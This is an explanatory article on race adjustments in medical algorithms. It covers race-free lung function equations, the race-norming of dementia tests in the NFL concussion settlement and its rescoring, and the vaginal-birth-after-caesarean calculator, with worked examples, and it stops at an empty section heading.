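The network published its race-free equation, GLI-Global, in 2022. It uses the same measurements but weights them so that each of the four groups has equal influence. White people made up 77.4% of the sample and African Americans 4.8%, so each Black participant counts about sixteen times as much as each white participant. The equal weights don't match the population of the world or of any country.

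A 2021 American Thoracic Society workshop on race ended without consensus. After five more studies appeared, most participants agreed to recommend the GLI-Global equation for everyone, and the European Respiratory Society endorsed their statement in 2023. Bhakta and colleagues describe the equation as "a race composite and not truly race agnostic". They warn of possible harm to patients near a threshold, but put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to keep using race.

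Equal weighting also caused a technical problem. Graham, Marcoux and colleagues (2025), in *Anomalous Differences Between the Global Lung Function Initiative 2023 and 2012 Spirometry*, show that GLI-Global gives each group a fixed weight at all ages, although the groups' shares of the data vary with age. White participants, who have the largest average volumes, are especially numerous among the oldest adults. As a result, a change in the mix of people appears in the equation as slower ageing of the lungs. At average height, the equation predicts a higher FVC for women over 78 and men over 91 than GLI-2012 predicts for any of the four groups. In men aged 90 to 95, a single heavily weighted Northeast Asian participant sharply increased his group's influence.

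Graham and colleagues recommend the simple average of the four GLI-2012 predictions, which also needs no race input and changes normally with age. The two averages give similar expected values for most adults, so the flaw in the race-free equation is more a reason to repair it than to bring back race.

Adoption is incomplete. Mass General Brigham's *Efforts underway to end race based lung function assessments* reports that its own hospitals and those of the University of California, San Francisco have switched. Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 66 American lung specialists for *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation*. According to Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 64% preferred the race-averaged equations and 9% the race-specific ones. Nearly all respondents worked at academic centres, and only 29% of those invited replied, so support among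 ordinary practitioners could be quite different.

### Whose results change

Scientific American describes the main attempt to estimate the consequences, a study in which James Diao and colleagues applied both equations to data from more than 300,000 people and scaled the changes to the United States. The projections, published in 2024, include these:

| Projected change with GLI-Global | Black people | White people |
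|---|---|---|
| Low volume with a normal ratio | +2.34 million | −5.37 million |
| Moderate or severe COPD | +428,000 | −1.10 million |
| Moderate or severe work impairment | +638,000 | −938,000 |
| Failing the firefighting standard | +754,000 | −1.27 million |
| Veterans' disability pay per year | +$1.10 billion | −$0.52 billion |

As with the kidney equation, most people the change reclassifies are not Black. Across all groups, 7.16 million people would lose a finding of low lung volume and 2.46 million would gain one. The new equation lowers the expected values for white and Hispanic patients, so it could miss disease in them, as the old equations may have done in Black patients.

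The totals assume that everyone takes the test and that every agency switches, so they include, for example, people who will never apply to be firefighters. The VA has questioned the study's estimates, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator*.

*Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* found that, at a hospital that serves many poor patients, adopting the equations changed the FVC reading from normal to abnormal in 16.0% of Black patients' tests and never from abnormal to normal. The reading changed from abnormal to normal in 12.1% of white patients' tests and 8% of Hispanic patients' tests. In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, Moffett, Bowerman and colleagues (2023) found that nearly 40% more Black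 patients had a restrictive pattern, the sign of small or stiff lungs, with race-neutral equations.

The effect on lung transplants would have been small. Black and Asian candidates would have moved up an average of 21 places on the 2020 American waiting list, or 4.3 fewer days of waiting according to Horsfall and colleagues' review. White and Hispanic candidates would have waited 1.1 days longer. Spirometry no longer affects priority under the current allocation score, but doctors still use it to decide whom to refer.

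Diao and colleagues also found that the two sets of equations predicted symptoms, new lung disease and death about equally well. They used the C-statistic, which is the chance that, in a random pair of people where only one had the outcome, that person had the lower score. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The C-statistics for the two sets of equations never differed by more than 0.011.

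That result is less informative than it looks, because switching equations moves nearly all Black patients' scores in one direction and so barely changes their order among themselves. Only comparisons between people of different racial groups can change much. The data on new asthma and COPD came from the UK Biobank, a British volunteer study whose participants were 95% white, so fewer than one in ten pairs included people of different races. The equations did differ at the lower limit of normal, where doctors make decisions. For most outcomes, GLI-Global flagged more of the Black participants, both among those who had the outcome and among those who didn't. It flagged fewer of the white and Hispanic participants in both categories.

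### When a lower score costs an operation

Surgeons use spirometry to judge whether a patient with lung cancer can manage after losing part of a lung. A low result can rule out an operation that might cure the cancer.

Sidra Bonner and colleagues examined this risk in 2023. Physician's Weekly (2023) reports that they had data on 515 African American patients who had undergone lung cancer surgery, and that 15 of the 16 hospitals involved used race correction. They also sent surgeons descriptions of hypothetical patients. According to Horsfall and colleagues, 79% of surgeons recommended surgery for the Black patient when the description included race-corrected results, compared with 53% when it included race-free results.

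A drop of 26 points is large, but the drop in actual operations would probably be smaller. AJMC's *Elimination of PFTs might worsen disparities for African American patients* notes that few of the invited surgeons took part and that those who did couldn't ask for an exercise test. Guidelines recommend further tests for patients whose spirometry results are too low.

*Association of preoperative lung function with complications* (2024) casts doubt on whether the lower score reveals a real danger, in which case some of the refusals would protect patients. Among patients who had a lobe of the lung removed for cancer, the choice of equation made no meaningful difference to how lung function related to complications. But race had a larger separate effect on complications when the model used race-free scores than when it used race-specific ones. If poor lung function raises the risk, this most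 likely means that Black patients had fewer complications than white patients with the same race-free score, so that score would overstate the danger for Black patients. However, surgeons had already judged everyone in the study fit for the operation, so the finding may not hold for the patients they turned away.

### How much of the gap counts as damage

Adibi and Sadatsafavi propose a way to read the assumption built into an averaged reference. They measure how far GLI-Global moves from the Black reference towards the white one:

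share = (GLI-Global − Black reference) ÷ (white reference − Black reference)

A share of 0 treats the whole gap as normal for Black patients, and a share of 1 treats it all as a deficit. They estimate the share for FEV1 at 62%, using data on 2,089 Black adults from a US health survey. In the example at the start of the section, the averaged reference would then be 3.4 + 0.62 × 0.6, or 3.77 litres.

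They interpret 62% as the share of the gap that GLI-Global attributes to social conditions, such as pollution and poverty. An earlier study, which both co-authored, attributed only 26.3% of the gap to such conditions. With a reference based on that figure, the predicted value would be 3.56 litres, and the patient's 2.7 litres would be 76% of predicted. For Asian Americans, GLI-Global implies that social conditions account for 39% of the gap, while the estimate from data is 6.6%.

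The comparison shows that averaging isn't neutral, but 26.3% is a weak benchmark. The same health survey records people's circumstances as adults, while much of the damage may occur before birth and in childhood, when the lungs are growing. Measuring those early conditions badly makes their effect look smaller. Bhakta and colleagues cite a review in which social and economic factors explained between 2% and 43% of the Black–white gap in FEV1, depending on the study. They also cite research, mostly in white populations, that links social disadvantage to a loss of 300 to 400 millilitres. That loss is large compared with the racial gap of about 600 millilitres, although the average Black and white person are not at opposite ends of the social scale. The 62% figure is above the published estimates, but the data can't exclude it.

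The social interpretation also doesn't fit everything the equation does. GLI-Global lowers the expected value for white patients too. A white patient with an FEV1 of 2.7 litres goes from 68% to 72% of predicted, a change that no belief about harm to Black people's lungs could justify. In women over 78, the expected FVC is higher than even the white reference, which would make the implied share more than 100%. The 62% is better understood as a by-product of weighting four groups equally than as a judgement about social causes.

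### What the mortality studies can settle

Nobody can check a reference value directly in sick people, so reformers turned to later outcomes. In 2012 Burney and Hooper showed that Black and white Americans with the same FVC in litres had the same risk of death. Gaffney and colleagues found that Black participants' higher death rate disappeared after adjustment for FVC in litres or for FVC as a percentage of the white reference. Studies like these were a large part of the case for the 2023 recommendation.

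These findings show that a race-free score meets the criterion the fairness literature calls sufficiency, which means that the same score carries the same risk for Black and white patients. Race-specific scores fail this criterion because they give the same score to patients with different risks. A Black patient at 79% of the Black reference has an FEV1 of 2.7 litres, while a white patient at 79% of the white reference has about 3.2 litres, and the Black patient has the higher risk of death.

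Race-specific z-scores instead meet independence, which requires scores to have the same distribution in each racial group. GLI-Global doesn't meet it, because its z-scores are lower on average for Black people, even though it doesn't use race as an input. Sufficiency requires people with the same score to have the same death rate, whatever their race. No score can meet both standards here, because two groups with the same distribution of scores and the same death rate at every score would have the same overall death rate, and Black and white Americans don't. Adibi and Sadatsafavi conclude that sufficiency suits medical care, but that independence may suit hiring, where it keeps pass rates equal.

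They also show how misleading a test based on mortality can be. They added a deliberately absurd reference that expects the same FEV1 of everyone, regardless of age, sex, height or race, and tested all three on people with or at risk of lung disease. The figures are C-statistics:

| Outcome | GLI-2012 | GLI-Global | Same FEV1 for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 10 years | 0.604 | 0.640 | 0.787 |
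| Death within 30 years | 0.568 | 0.592 | 0.747 |
| Breathlessness on exertion | 0.643 | 0.649 | 0.653 |
| Wheezing in the past year | 0.599 | 0.605 | 0.597 |

The absurd reference predicts death best because it does not adjust for age. Older people exhale less air and die sooner, so a low score partly reflects old age. Not adjusting for race can improve prediction in the same way. Black Americans die younger for many reasons unrelated to their lungs, so any score that runs lower in Black people will tend to predict death a little better. Bhakta and colleagues acknowledge that lung disease is not a significant cause of the racial gap in mortality.

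This makes the matching death rates at each FVC weaker evidence of hidden lung disease. The rates could match by coincidence if poverty shortened Black people's lives and their smaller lungs were harmless.

Comparisons among Black people avoid part of this problem. Ekström and Mannino (2022), in *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis*, found that Black adults whose FEV1 was normal by the Black reference but impaired by the white one had a 48% higher rate of breathlessness and almost double the mortality of Black adults who were normal by both. Race can't explain this difference, since everyone compared was Black, but poverty could. People with lower lung function also tend to do worse at any level, so a similar comparison between white people with higher and lower lung function would probably show a gap too. Still, the study shows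 that the Black reference labels as normal a group whose health is noticeably worse.

Outcomes directly related to lung health are the fairest test of the race term, and it has not improved their prediction. Elmaleh-Sachs and colleagues found that race-specific scores predicted hospital stays and deaths from chronic lung disease no better than averaged ones. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* (Non, Bailey and colleagues, 2023) found that, in two groups of smokers, race-specific scores were no better at accounting for breathlessness or damage on lung scans. These findings are good evidence that doctors lose little by dropping race when they diagnose and treat lung disease. They are much weaker evidence that the extra diagnoses are correct, and they don't cover surgery, where the same race-free score may mean a lower risk for Black patients.

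### Measuring the body instead

At the same height, a person with longer legs and a shorter trunk has less room for lungs. Shah, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations*, tested whether body measurements could replace race as an input. They studied 159,893 healthy adults with no history of smoking, nearly all from the UK Biobank, with 3,367 from the US survey.

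In the American data, sitting height explained up to 26% of the Black–white gap in lung volume that remained after adjusting for age, sex and standing height, but in the British data it explained only 8%. (The 26% is unrelated to the similar figure for social conditions.) Smoke and air pollution, as the studies measured them, explained almost none of the gap. Shah and colleagues caution that current exposure is a poor guide to lifetime exposure, and that childhood conditions may already have affected body proportions.

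They then fitted equations to British data and tested them in both countries. The table gives the average error in predicting a healthy Black participant's FVC, and how much further the error fell when they added race:

| Inputs besides age and sex | US error | Cut by adding race | UK error | Cut by adding race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing height | 0.62 litres | 29.5% | 0.75 litres | 47.4% |
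| Plus sitting height | 0.55 litres | 20.5% | 0.68 litres | 42.6% |
| Plus waist | 0.47 litres | 0.9% | 0.65 litres | 40.3% |

Body measurements could replace race almost completely in the American sample but fell far short in the British one. Adding immigration status lowered the British error to 0.51 litres but raised the error for Hispanic Americans from 0.38 to 0.55 litres. Race also transferred poorly, since equations that included it were less accurate for Asian and Hispanic Americans than the same equations without it.

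Sitting height is a more promising measurement than waist size, which changes over a lifetime. Obesity reduces lung function, so an equation that predicts lower lung volumes for people with large waists treats some of the harm of obesity as normal. Critics make the same objection to the race term. More accurate predictions for apparently healthy volunteers can't resolve this objection, because some of them may have undiagnosed damage.

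### Disability pay and jobs

Outside the clinic, many rules still require or recommend race-specific values. Most American states use some edition of the American Medical Association's *Guides to the Evaluation of Permanent Impairment* to decide compensation for injured workers. The *Guides* introduced a fixed adjustment for Black people in 1984, and the 2024 version still recommended race-based equations. Khazanchi and colleagues, three of whom proposed the change, report that the editorial panel voted in July 2024 to adopt the lung societies' standard, but the new text had not appeared a year later. OSHA, the VA and the federal institute for workplace safety research also require race-based equations in some programmes. The Social Security Administration's tables for total disability do not use race.

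Employers have used the adjustment to limit claims. In Baltimore in the 1990s, the manufacturer Owens Corning argued that Black workers could not join a lawsuit over asbestos damage because their lungs did not count as impaired under the race-specific standard. The company relied on the medical societies' guidelines. Judge Joseph Kaplan at first accepted race-based limits, then reversed himself in 1999.

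Khazanchi and colleagues want agencies to invite Black workers to seek new ratings, much as the transplant network corrected waiting times. They acknowledge that some other workers would lose money, and suggest allowing both kinds of equation for a limited period. They reply to those workers that the old values were no more correct than the new ones. But if neither equation measures disability well, a white miner whose payment falls has no better explanation for it than a Black miner had under the old rules.

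Spirometry results are only loosely related to the ability to work. In early studies, estimates of exercise capacity from FEV1 differed from the measured capacity by as much as 150%. An exercise test would assess the ability to work more directly, but the Social Security Administration began using breathing tests because it had thousands of applicants to assess.

For firefighters the incentives are reversed, since a lower score can disqualify an applicant. The cotton dust rule was meant to prevent the outcome now projected, in which 754,000 more Black adults fail the standard. *Understanding Firefighter Qualification Under Race-Neutral Spirometry* (Baugh, Bhakta and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem as the fire association's guidelines are changing. In a 2023 statement, Bhakta and colleagues suggested assessing borderline applicants by other means, or hiring them with closer monitoring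 and better protection. They found no data on whether Black workers' lower average lung volumes put them at more risk on the job.

Two proposals would make the choice of reference equation matter less. Replying to a critic in *Author Reply*, Cooper and Stanojevic (2026) call for a review of decisions based on thresholds because every reference equation has limits. A test taken before a worker starts the job would often be a better standard than any equation, since a later drop from that result shows lost lung function whatever the worker's race.

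## Dementia test scores in the American football settlement

Like lung specialists, doctors who test for dementia want to know how far a patient has declined but rarely have a result from before the illness. They compare the patient with similar healthy people, using tables called norms. Some norms are separate for Black and white people. In 2020 two retired players sued the National Football League (NFL) because these norms affected which players received money for brain damage.

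### From a raw score to a finding of impairment

A neuropsychological test produces a raw score, usually the number of correct answers. The same raw score may be normal for a man of 80 and worrying for a man of 40, so the neuropsychologist converts it into a T-score, which is the z-score from lung testing on a different scale:

T = 50 + 10 × z-score

An average person gets 50, and each standard deviation below average takes off 10 points. The comparison group is usually healthy people of similar age, and often of the same sex and education level. A 2004 manual by Robert Heaton and colleagues also has separate comparison groups for African American and white adults.

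The NFL settlement used such scores to decide which players were ill enough to qualify for an award. Henry and Davenport's *Class Action Complaint for Money Damages* (2020), which began the players' suit, quotes the settlement's rules. To count as having early dementia ("Level 1.5"), a player had to perform about 1.7 to 1.8 standard deviations below his expected level before injury, which corresponds to a T-score of about 32 or 33. Moderate dementia ("Level 2") required a performance about 2 standard deviations below that level, or a T-score of 30. A milder Level 1, at 1.5 standard deviations, did not qualify for a monetary award. The programme required a pattern of low scores in areas such as memory and language, rather than a single low score.

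### Why some norms separate Black and white patients

Researchers created separate norms because healthy Black Americans scored well below white Americans on many tests. Gasquoine (2009), in *Race-Norming of Neuropsychological Tests*, describes the aim as reducing false positives. The American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology states in its *Position Statement on Use of Race as a Factor* (2021) that most tests have mainly white reference groups. It attributes the gap in scores to schooling, nutrition, health care, discrimination, pollution and flaws in the tests, and rejects any inborn difference.

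In an invented memory test, healthy white people of a certain age and education average 48 correct answers and healthy Black people of the same age and education average 44, with a standard deviation of 8 in both groups. In this example, dementia lowers scores by 16 points on average, and scores follow a bell curve. The table shows the results for Black people under each norm if a doctor diagnoses impairment when a score is at least 1.8 standard deviations below the expected score.

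| | White norm | Black norm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 48 | 44 |
| T-score for 33 correct answers | 31 | 36 |
| Highest score that counts as impaired | 33 | 29 |
| Healthy Black people wrongly diagnosed | 10% | 4% |
| Black people with dementia correctly diagnosed | 76% | 58% |

Compared with the white norm, the Black norm results in 6 fewer false diagnoses per 100 healthy Black people, but 18 more missed cases per 100 Black people with dementia. Black patients then have the same error rates as white patients assessed with the white norm: 4% of healthy people are falsely diagnosed, and 58% of dementia cases are missed. Race-based norms can therefore meet the standard of equal error rates if the four-point gap in scores among healthy people is real and unrelated to disease. When Gasquoine reviewed the subject, the effect of actual race-based norms on missed cases was unknown.

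In a clinic, false positives are a legitimate worry. A healthy person may get needless treatment, and a child whom a school wrongly labels as impaired may carry the stigma for years. *The Misguided Veneration of Averageness in Clinical Neuroscience* argues more broadly against a single national norm, on the grounds that someone can perform at a completely average level for their background and still look abnormal. But the academy points out that a missed diagnosis can also deprive a child of support or a patient of treatment, so the better norm depends on how the result will be used.

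### What changes when impairment brings money

Starting in 2011, thousands of retired players sued the NFL, accusing it of playing down the danger of repeated head injuries. The NFL settled without admitting wrongdoing, and a judge approved the settlement in 2015. It offered between $25,000 and $5 million for dementia and certain other brain diseases, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Timely medical reports remain a challenge for NFL's concussion settlement program* (2025).

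Here the lower expected score worked against Black players. In the invented example, a white player with 33 correct answers meets the standard for Level 1.5, early dementia. A Black player with the same score doesn't reach the milder Level 1, and he would have to get four more answers wrong to meet the Level 1.5 standard.

The reason for accepting more missed cases also became much weaker in the settlement. A false positive mostly cost the league money, whereas a sick player whose case was missed lost an award that averaged about $600,000. The fund had no cap, so paying one player took nothing from another, unlike in kidney allocation. The NFL still had a legitimate interest in not paying healthy people, but using a separate norm for Black players put most of the burden of protecting that interest on them.

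The settlement was also supposed to measure each man's decline from his own earlier level, and a group average is a poor estimate of that level. A Black player who would once have scored 48 and now scores 33 has lost 15 points, but the Black norm counts only 11. The white norm makes the opposite error for a man who would once have scored 44 and now scores 33, counting 15 points when he has lost 11. Because both men now have the same score, either norm assigns them the same decline.

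### The lawsuit and the new rules

The settlement called for "demographically adjusted" scores but did not explicitly require the adjustment to include race. According to the complaint, the NFL and the lawyers for the whole class of players wrote a confidential guide for clinicians in 2017 that recommended the "full demographic correction", which included race. The NFL later accepted that race-based norms were not required, but argued that a clinician who left them out should have to explain why.

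Kevin Henry, who played eight seasons for the Pittsburgh Steelers, took the tests twice. In 2017 a doctor found him impaired in three areas, but the programme denied his claim. In 2019 a second clinician adjusted his scores for race and found that he did not qualify in any area. The clinician wrote that the different comparison groups "may account for some discrepancy" between the two results.

Najeh Davenport's case shows the effect of the norms more clearly, because it involves one set of tests. A doctor who did not use Black norms found in November 2019 that he qualified, and the programme told him he would be paid. The NFL appealed. It recalculated his scores with the Heaton norms and found no qualifying impairment in any area. On 20 August 2020 a special master, a court-appointed official who heard appeals, sent the case back for review. The special master noted that such adjustments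 could often determine whether a clinician found a player impaired.

Five days later Henry and Davenport sued, alleging that the NFL had deliberately discriminated to save money. Such intent is hard to establish from the norms alone, because the players' own lawyers had helped write the guide and the norms were common in the profession. Christopher Seeger, who led those lawyers, later apologised for failing to see the extent of the problem.

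There were also no public figures on awards by race. Only a quarter of the more than 2,000 men who had claimed for early to moderate dementia had qualified, according to WHYY's *NFL families seek to end 'race-norming' in $1B settlement*, and lawyers for Black players had asked for a racial breakdown but had not received one. A low approval rate does not by itself show racial bias, because the programme could have been strict with everyone.

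Judge Anita Brody dismissed the suit on 8 March 2021 as "an improper attack on the Settlement Agreement". But Good Morning America's *Judge orders NFL, class counsel to 'address the concerns' about race-norming* reports that she remained concerned about the norms and sent the NFL and the class lawyers to mediation. *Former Players Allege NFL Denies Concussion Settlement Benefits Based on Race* reports that Henry and Davenport later won permission to join the talks. After months of work with a panel of medical experts, the parties were close to a deal. On 1 October, Brody's *Order* (2021) gave them two weeks to file it.

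The deal banned all race norms, "whether Black or white", according to Athletic Business' *NFL to End Race-Based Brain Testing in $1B Settlement*, and let Black players have their old tests rescored or, in some cases, take new ones. Bloomberg Law's *NFL Settlement of Race-Norming Claims Gets Final Approval* (2022) reports that Brody approved the deal on 4 March 2022.

### What rescoring changed

The first results came that August, after the programme rescored the tests of 646 Black men. WHYY's *More Black NFL retirees win dementia cases in rescored tests* (2022) reports that nearly half now qualified for benefits. Sixty-one had early to moderate dementia, with awards averaging more than $600,000. Nearly 250 others had a milder condition and could get up to $35,000 in further testing and treatment. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that 308 men gained benefits.

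This is much stronger evidence than the approval rate, because the men and their answers stayed the same and only the scoring changed. But the programme began with the men who had the best chance. They had passed its other checks and, WHYY reports, would have qualified if they had been white. Thousands of others could ask for rescoring or a new test, but their cases might be weaker, so the result does not show that half of all rejected Black players were rejected because of race.

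Fewer than half of those 646 men qualified after rescoring, which is odd if they really would have qualified as white players. One possible reason is that the new norms are lower than the old norms for white people. In the invented example, a norm that pooled equal numbers of healthy Black and white people would have an average of 46 correct answers. A score of 33 would then be about 1.6 standard deviations below average, enough for Level 1 but not for a cash award. Such a norm would also make it harder for white players to qualify. As in lung testing, removing race from a comparison doesn't determine what the new standard should be.

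The 61 large awards come to at least $37 million, and the other benefits could add up to about $9 million. Together these are less than half the possible cost of $100 million or more reported in WHYY's *Judge approves fix to end 'race-norming' in NFL concussion deal*, though later claims would add to the total. By May 2025 the settlement had paid more than $1.3 billion to 1,846 players for all conditions.

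Some players still contend that race affected their claims. *NFL Players' Race Bias Claims Tossed In Concussion Case* (Curley, 2025) reports that a federal judge in Pennsylvania denied a motion by 16 of them in October 2025.

### The disability plans

The NFL's disability plans, which are separate from the concussion settlement, also used cognitive tests. In June 2021 the plans told their doctors to stop adjusting scores for race, but they did not change earlier decisions. Former players sued in September 2023. Bloomberg Law's *NFL Benefit Plans Strike Deal Over Cognitive Test Race-Norming* (2026) reports that the plans, which deny wrongdoing, have agreed to rescore tests that non-white players have taken since 2012. Like the transplant network, the plans would use recorded race to choose whose results to correct.

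A judge in Maryland gave the deal preliminary approval on 1 June 2026 and set a final hearing for 16 September, according to Mealey's *'Rescoring' Settlement In NFL Benefits Lawsuit Wins Preliminary Approval* (2026). *NFL Players' Disability Class Case Receives Preliminary Approval* (2026), a press release from the players' lead law firm, Beasley Allen, promises "complete relief" to everyone the adjustments affected, but the court filing describes the number of players who might receive more money as unknown.

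### What neuropsychologists recommend

In its 2021 statement, the American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology supported removing race from the interpretation of tests, but warned that deleting it from the tables of norms, or comparing everyone with white people, would not solve the problem. It wanted researchers to measure the social conditions that race stands in for, and expected progress to be slow. Anthony Stringer, who chaired the subcommittee behind the statement, also served on the NFL-funded panel that was developing the replacement norms, according to Good Morning America's *Neuropsychologists call for elimination of race-norming in clinical tests*. He said the two groups communicated but did not coordinate.

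Two other professional bodies, the Sports Neuropsychology Society and the National Academy of Neuropsychology, were more protective of existing practice. In *A Joint Statement by the Sports Neuropsychology Society* (June 2022), they called norms that include race "acceptable practice" and objected to the name "race-based norms" because race is only one of several variables in them. They said the choice of norms should depend on the clinician's judgement.

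All three organisations wanted clinicians to keep that discretion. This is reasonable in a clinic, where a neuropsychologist can ask about a patient's school and former job and talk to the family, but it is a poor defence of the settlement, where the NFL challenged clinicians who had used their discretion to leave race out. *Neuropsychological test performance of former American football players*, a study that scored players without race norms, criticises the use of such norms in a "rigid algorithm" for compensation on these grounds. Discretion can also lead different clinicians to reach different results from the same answers, as happened to Henry.

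### Reading level and other substitutes

Years of schooling are a rough measure of education, particularly for older Black Americans who went to segregated schools with less money and shorter terms. In 2002 Jennifer Manly and colleagues tested whether the quality of schooling could explain the gap in scores. They compared older Black and white people in northern Manhattan who had no dementia and had spent about as many years in school. The Black participants scored lower on tests of memory, reasoning and other abilities. After the researchers adjusted for how well people could read words aloud, which they used as a sign of school quality, the differences on most of the tests were no longer statistically significant.

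That makes reading level the most promising replacement for race. In the invented example, the expected score under a reading-based norm might be 44 for a player who had gone to a bad school and 48 for one who had gone to a good school, whatever their race. This norm would distinguish between two Black players whom the old norm treated alike. But the man with the worse education would still have to score lower before he could be paid, and if brain damage had weakened his reading, the norm would underestimate both his earlier ability and his decline.

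A study in the International Neuropsychological Society's *Poster Session 11 Program Schedule* found that both race and neighbourhood disadvantage were associated with performance on tests of attention, and proposed taking neighbourhood into account when interpreting scores. It also suggested that disadvantage may harm the brain's blood supply through poor health care and lack of food. If so, a norm that expects lower scores from people in poor areas would treat some brain disease as normal, which is also the main objection to separate standards for lung function.

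Comparing a player's scores with his own earlier results avoids most of these problems, as it does with workers' lung tests. The settlement offered retired players a baseline examination partly for this purpose, and more than 12,000 had attended one by August 2020. But this comparison can't detect damage that football did before a player's first test.

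## Childbirth and infant infection calculators that dropped race

Two American calculators that used race make predictions that doctors can later check, unlike lung and memory norms. One is for childbirth after a caesarean and the other is for urinary infections in feverish small children. Both used to predict a lower probability for Black patients than for others with the same history. Their developers published race-free versions in 2021 and 2022.

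### The 2007 childbirth calculator

A woman who has had one caesarean can plan another or attempt a vaginal birth. Her chance of success matters a good deal to the choice. A successful attempt avoids an operation whose risks grow with each repeat, but a failed one leads to an unplanned caesarean during labour, which is riskier than a planned one.

William Grobman and colleagues built a calculator for that chance in *Development of a nomogram for prediction of vaginal birth after cesarean delivery* (2007). They used the records of 7,660 women who had attempted a vaginal birth at 19 academic hospitals. Each had one earlier caesarean and was carrying a single baby, head down, at full term. The formula needs only what a doctor can find out at the first prenatal visit:

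w = 3.766 − 0.039 × age − 0.060 × BMI − 0.671 [if Black] − 0.680 [if Hispanic] + 0.888 [if any earlier vaginal birth] + 1.003 [if a vaginal birth since the caesarean] − 0.632 [if the reason for the caesarean may recur]

The chance of a vaginal birth is e^w / (1 + e^w). BMI is body mass index before pregnancy. A stalled labour counts as a reason that may recur, but a baby lying feet first does not.

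Some websites print different coefficients. CalcBee's *VBAC Risk Score Calculator* uses 0.067 for BMI and 0.468 for Hispanic women. The original paper's points chart, as reproduced in Medical Algorithms' *Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Calculator*, uses about ten points for each unit of w. It subtracts 0.6 points per unit of BMI and 7 points for a Hispanic woman, which is consistent with coefficients of 0.060 and 0.680.

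For a 30-year-old white woman with a BMI of 25, no earlier vaginal birth and a caesarean for a reason that is unlikely to recur, w is 3.766 − 1.170 − 1.500 = 1.096, which gives a 75% chance of a vaginal birth. If her record listed her as Black, w would fall to 0.425 and her chance to 60%. A Hispanic woman with the same history would also have a 60% chance. If the white woman's caesarean had been for a stalled labour, her chance would be 61%, so the race term lowered the estimate about as much as a stalled labour did.

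The race factors halve the odds of a successful vaginal birth after c-section, for example from 3 to 1 (a 75% chance) to about 1.5 to 1 (60%). Slides from New York City incorrectly state that they halve the chance of success, which would be a larger change. UCSF Bixby Center's *A patient-led approach to vaginal birth after c-section* puts the reduction in that chance at 5 to 15 percentage points. The reduction is largest for women whose chances are near the middle of the range, who probably have the hardest decision to make.

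### How a low score can discourage an attempt

If an obstetrician supports an attempt at vaginal birth only when the estimate is at least 65%, the white woman in the example can try and the Black woman can't, even though their medical histories are the same. The Black woman then has a second caesarean, which makes any third birth riskier, and nobody finds out whether the estimate was right for her.

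*Automating Racism* found that clinicians who kept to strict cut-offs steered low-scoring Black and Hispanic patients towards repeat caesareans. Some clinicians didn't explain how the calculator worked, so patients had to discover for themselves that race had lowered their score. In 2019 and 2020 the researchers interviewed 12 obstetricians, 5 midwives and 31 pregnant or recently pregnant patients at four sites, and recorded 14 prenatal visits. A study of this kind is good evidence that the harm happens, but it can't show how often.

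Darshali Vyas, then a Harvard medical student, and five colleagues published the first prominent critique in *Women's Health Issues* in 2019. According to Consumer Reports, they argued that the calculator's three choices (African American, Hispanic or neither) were imprecise and unscientific. The New York slides link the race term to an older belief that non-white women have differently shaped pelvises. In 1886 an anatomist described one narrow type of pelvis as an "animalized arrangement" found in "lower races". This history doesn't show that Grobman's coefficients were wrong, since they came from hospital records, but it helps explain why a deduction for race could seem to reflect anatomy.

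### An outcome that doctors help to decide

Clinicians partly control the outcome the calculator predicts, so its race term may reflect their habits. This isn't quite label bias, because the records of which women had a caesarean are correct.

Suppose 75% of labours in both groups would end in a vaginal birth if every doctor waited equally long. If doctors perform a caesarean early on one in five of the Black women whose labours would have succeeded, the recorded success rate for Black women will be 60% (0.8 × 75%). A regression on those records would produce the old calculator's two estimates almost exactly, even with no physical difference between the women. A doctor who sees the 60% estimate may also give up on a slow labour sooner, so the next set of records will seem to confirm it.

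These numbers are invented, and the registry can't show how much of the real gap arose this way. Even if all of it did, the lower figure could be an accurate forecast for a woman who gives birth in the same hospital with the same doctors, and she might well want to know it. But the way to help her would then be to find a more patient obstetrician, not to plan a caesarean.

### The 2021 model

Grobman's group, part of a federally funded research network, returned to the same registry and fitted a new formula to 11,687 attempts, 74% of which had ended in a vaginal birth. It left out race, replaced BMI with separate terms for height and weight, and added high blood pressure that was already under treatment before pregnancy. Medical Algorithms' *Model of Grobman et al for predicting vaginal birth after cesarean delivery* gives the coefficients:

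X = −5.952 − 0.023 × age − 0.024 × weight in kg + 0.056 × height in cm − 0.597 [if labour stalled last time] − 0.966 [if treated chronic hypertension]

An earlier vaginal birth adds 0.868 to X if it came before the caesarean, or 1.869 if the woman has had one since. X is converted into a probability in the same way as w.

If the woman in the example is 163 cm tall, her BMI of 25 means she weighs 66.4 kg. Her X is 0.892 and her estimated chance is 71%, whatever her race. The change raises the estimate by 11 percentage points for a Black woman and lowers it by 4 for a white woman. If the woman in the example takes medicine for long-standing high blood pressure, her estimate drops to 48%.

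The new model has a C-statistic of 0.75, the same as the old one, so dropping race did not make the ranking worse. But that doesn't show that an estimate of 71% is right for both Black and white women.

Hypertension also explains little of the old difference. Treated hypertension would have to be about 69 percentage points more common among the Black women than among the white women to account for the whole 0.671 (0.671 ÷ 0.966). If it were 10 points more common, it would account for about a seventh. The 2021 model mostly leaves out the difference for Black women. Height may explain more of the old deduction for Hispanic women. If they were 5 cm shorter on average at the same BMI, the new formula would lower w by about 0.18, a little over a quarter of that deduction.

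The new formula therefore almost certainly overestimates Black women's chances in the registry and underestimates white women's. But the registry's births took place between 1999 and 2002, according to the official calculator, MFMU Network's *Vaginal Birth After Cesarean*. *Validation of a new calculator* tested both versions on 225 more recent patients, of whom 83 were African American or Hispanic. Of those 83 women, 76% gave birth vaginally, compared with average predictions of 60% from the old calculator and 69% from the new one. With so few women, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 85%, so the result counts against the old calculator but is compatible with the new one.

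### What changed in maternity wards

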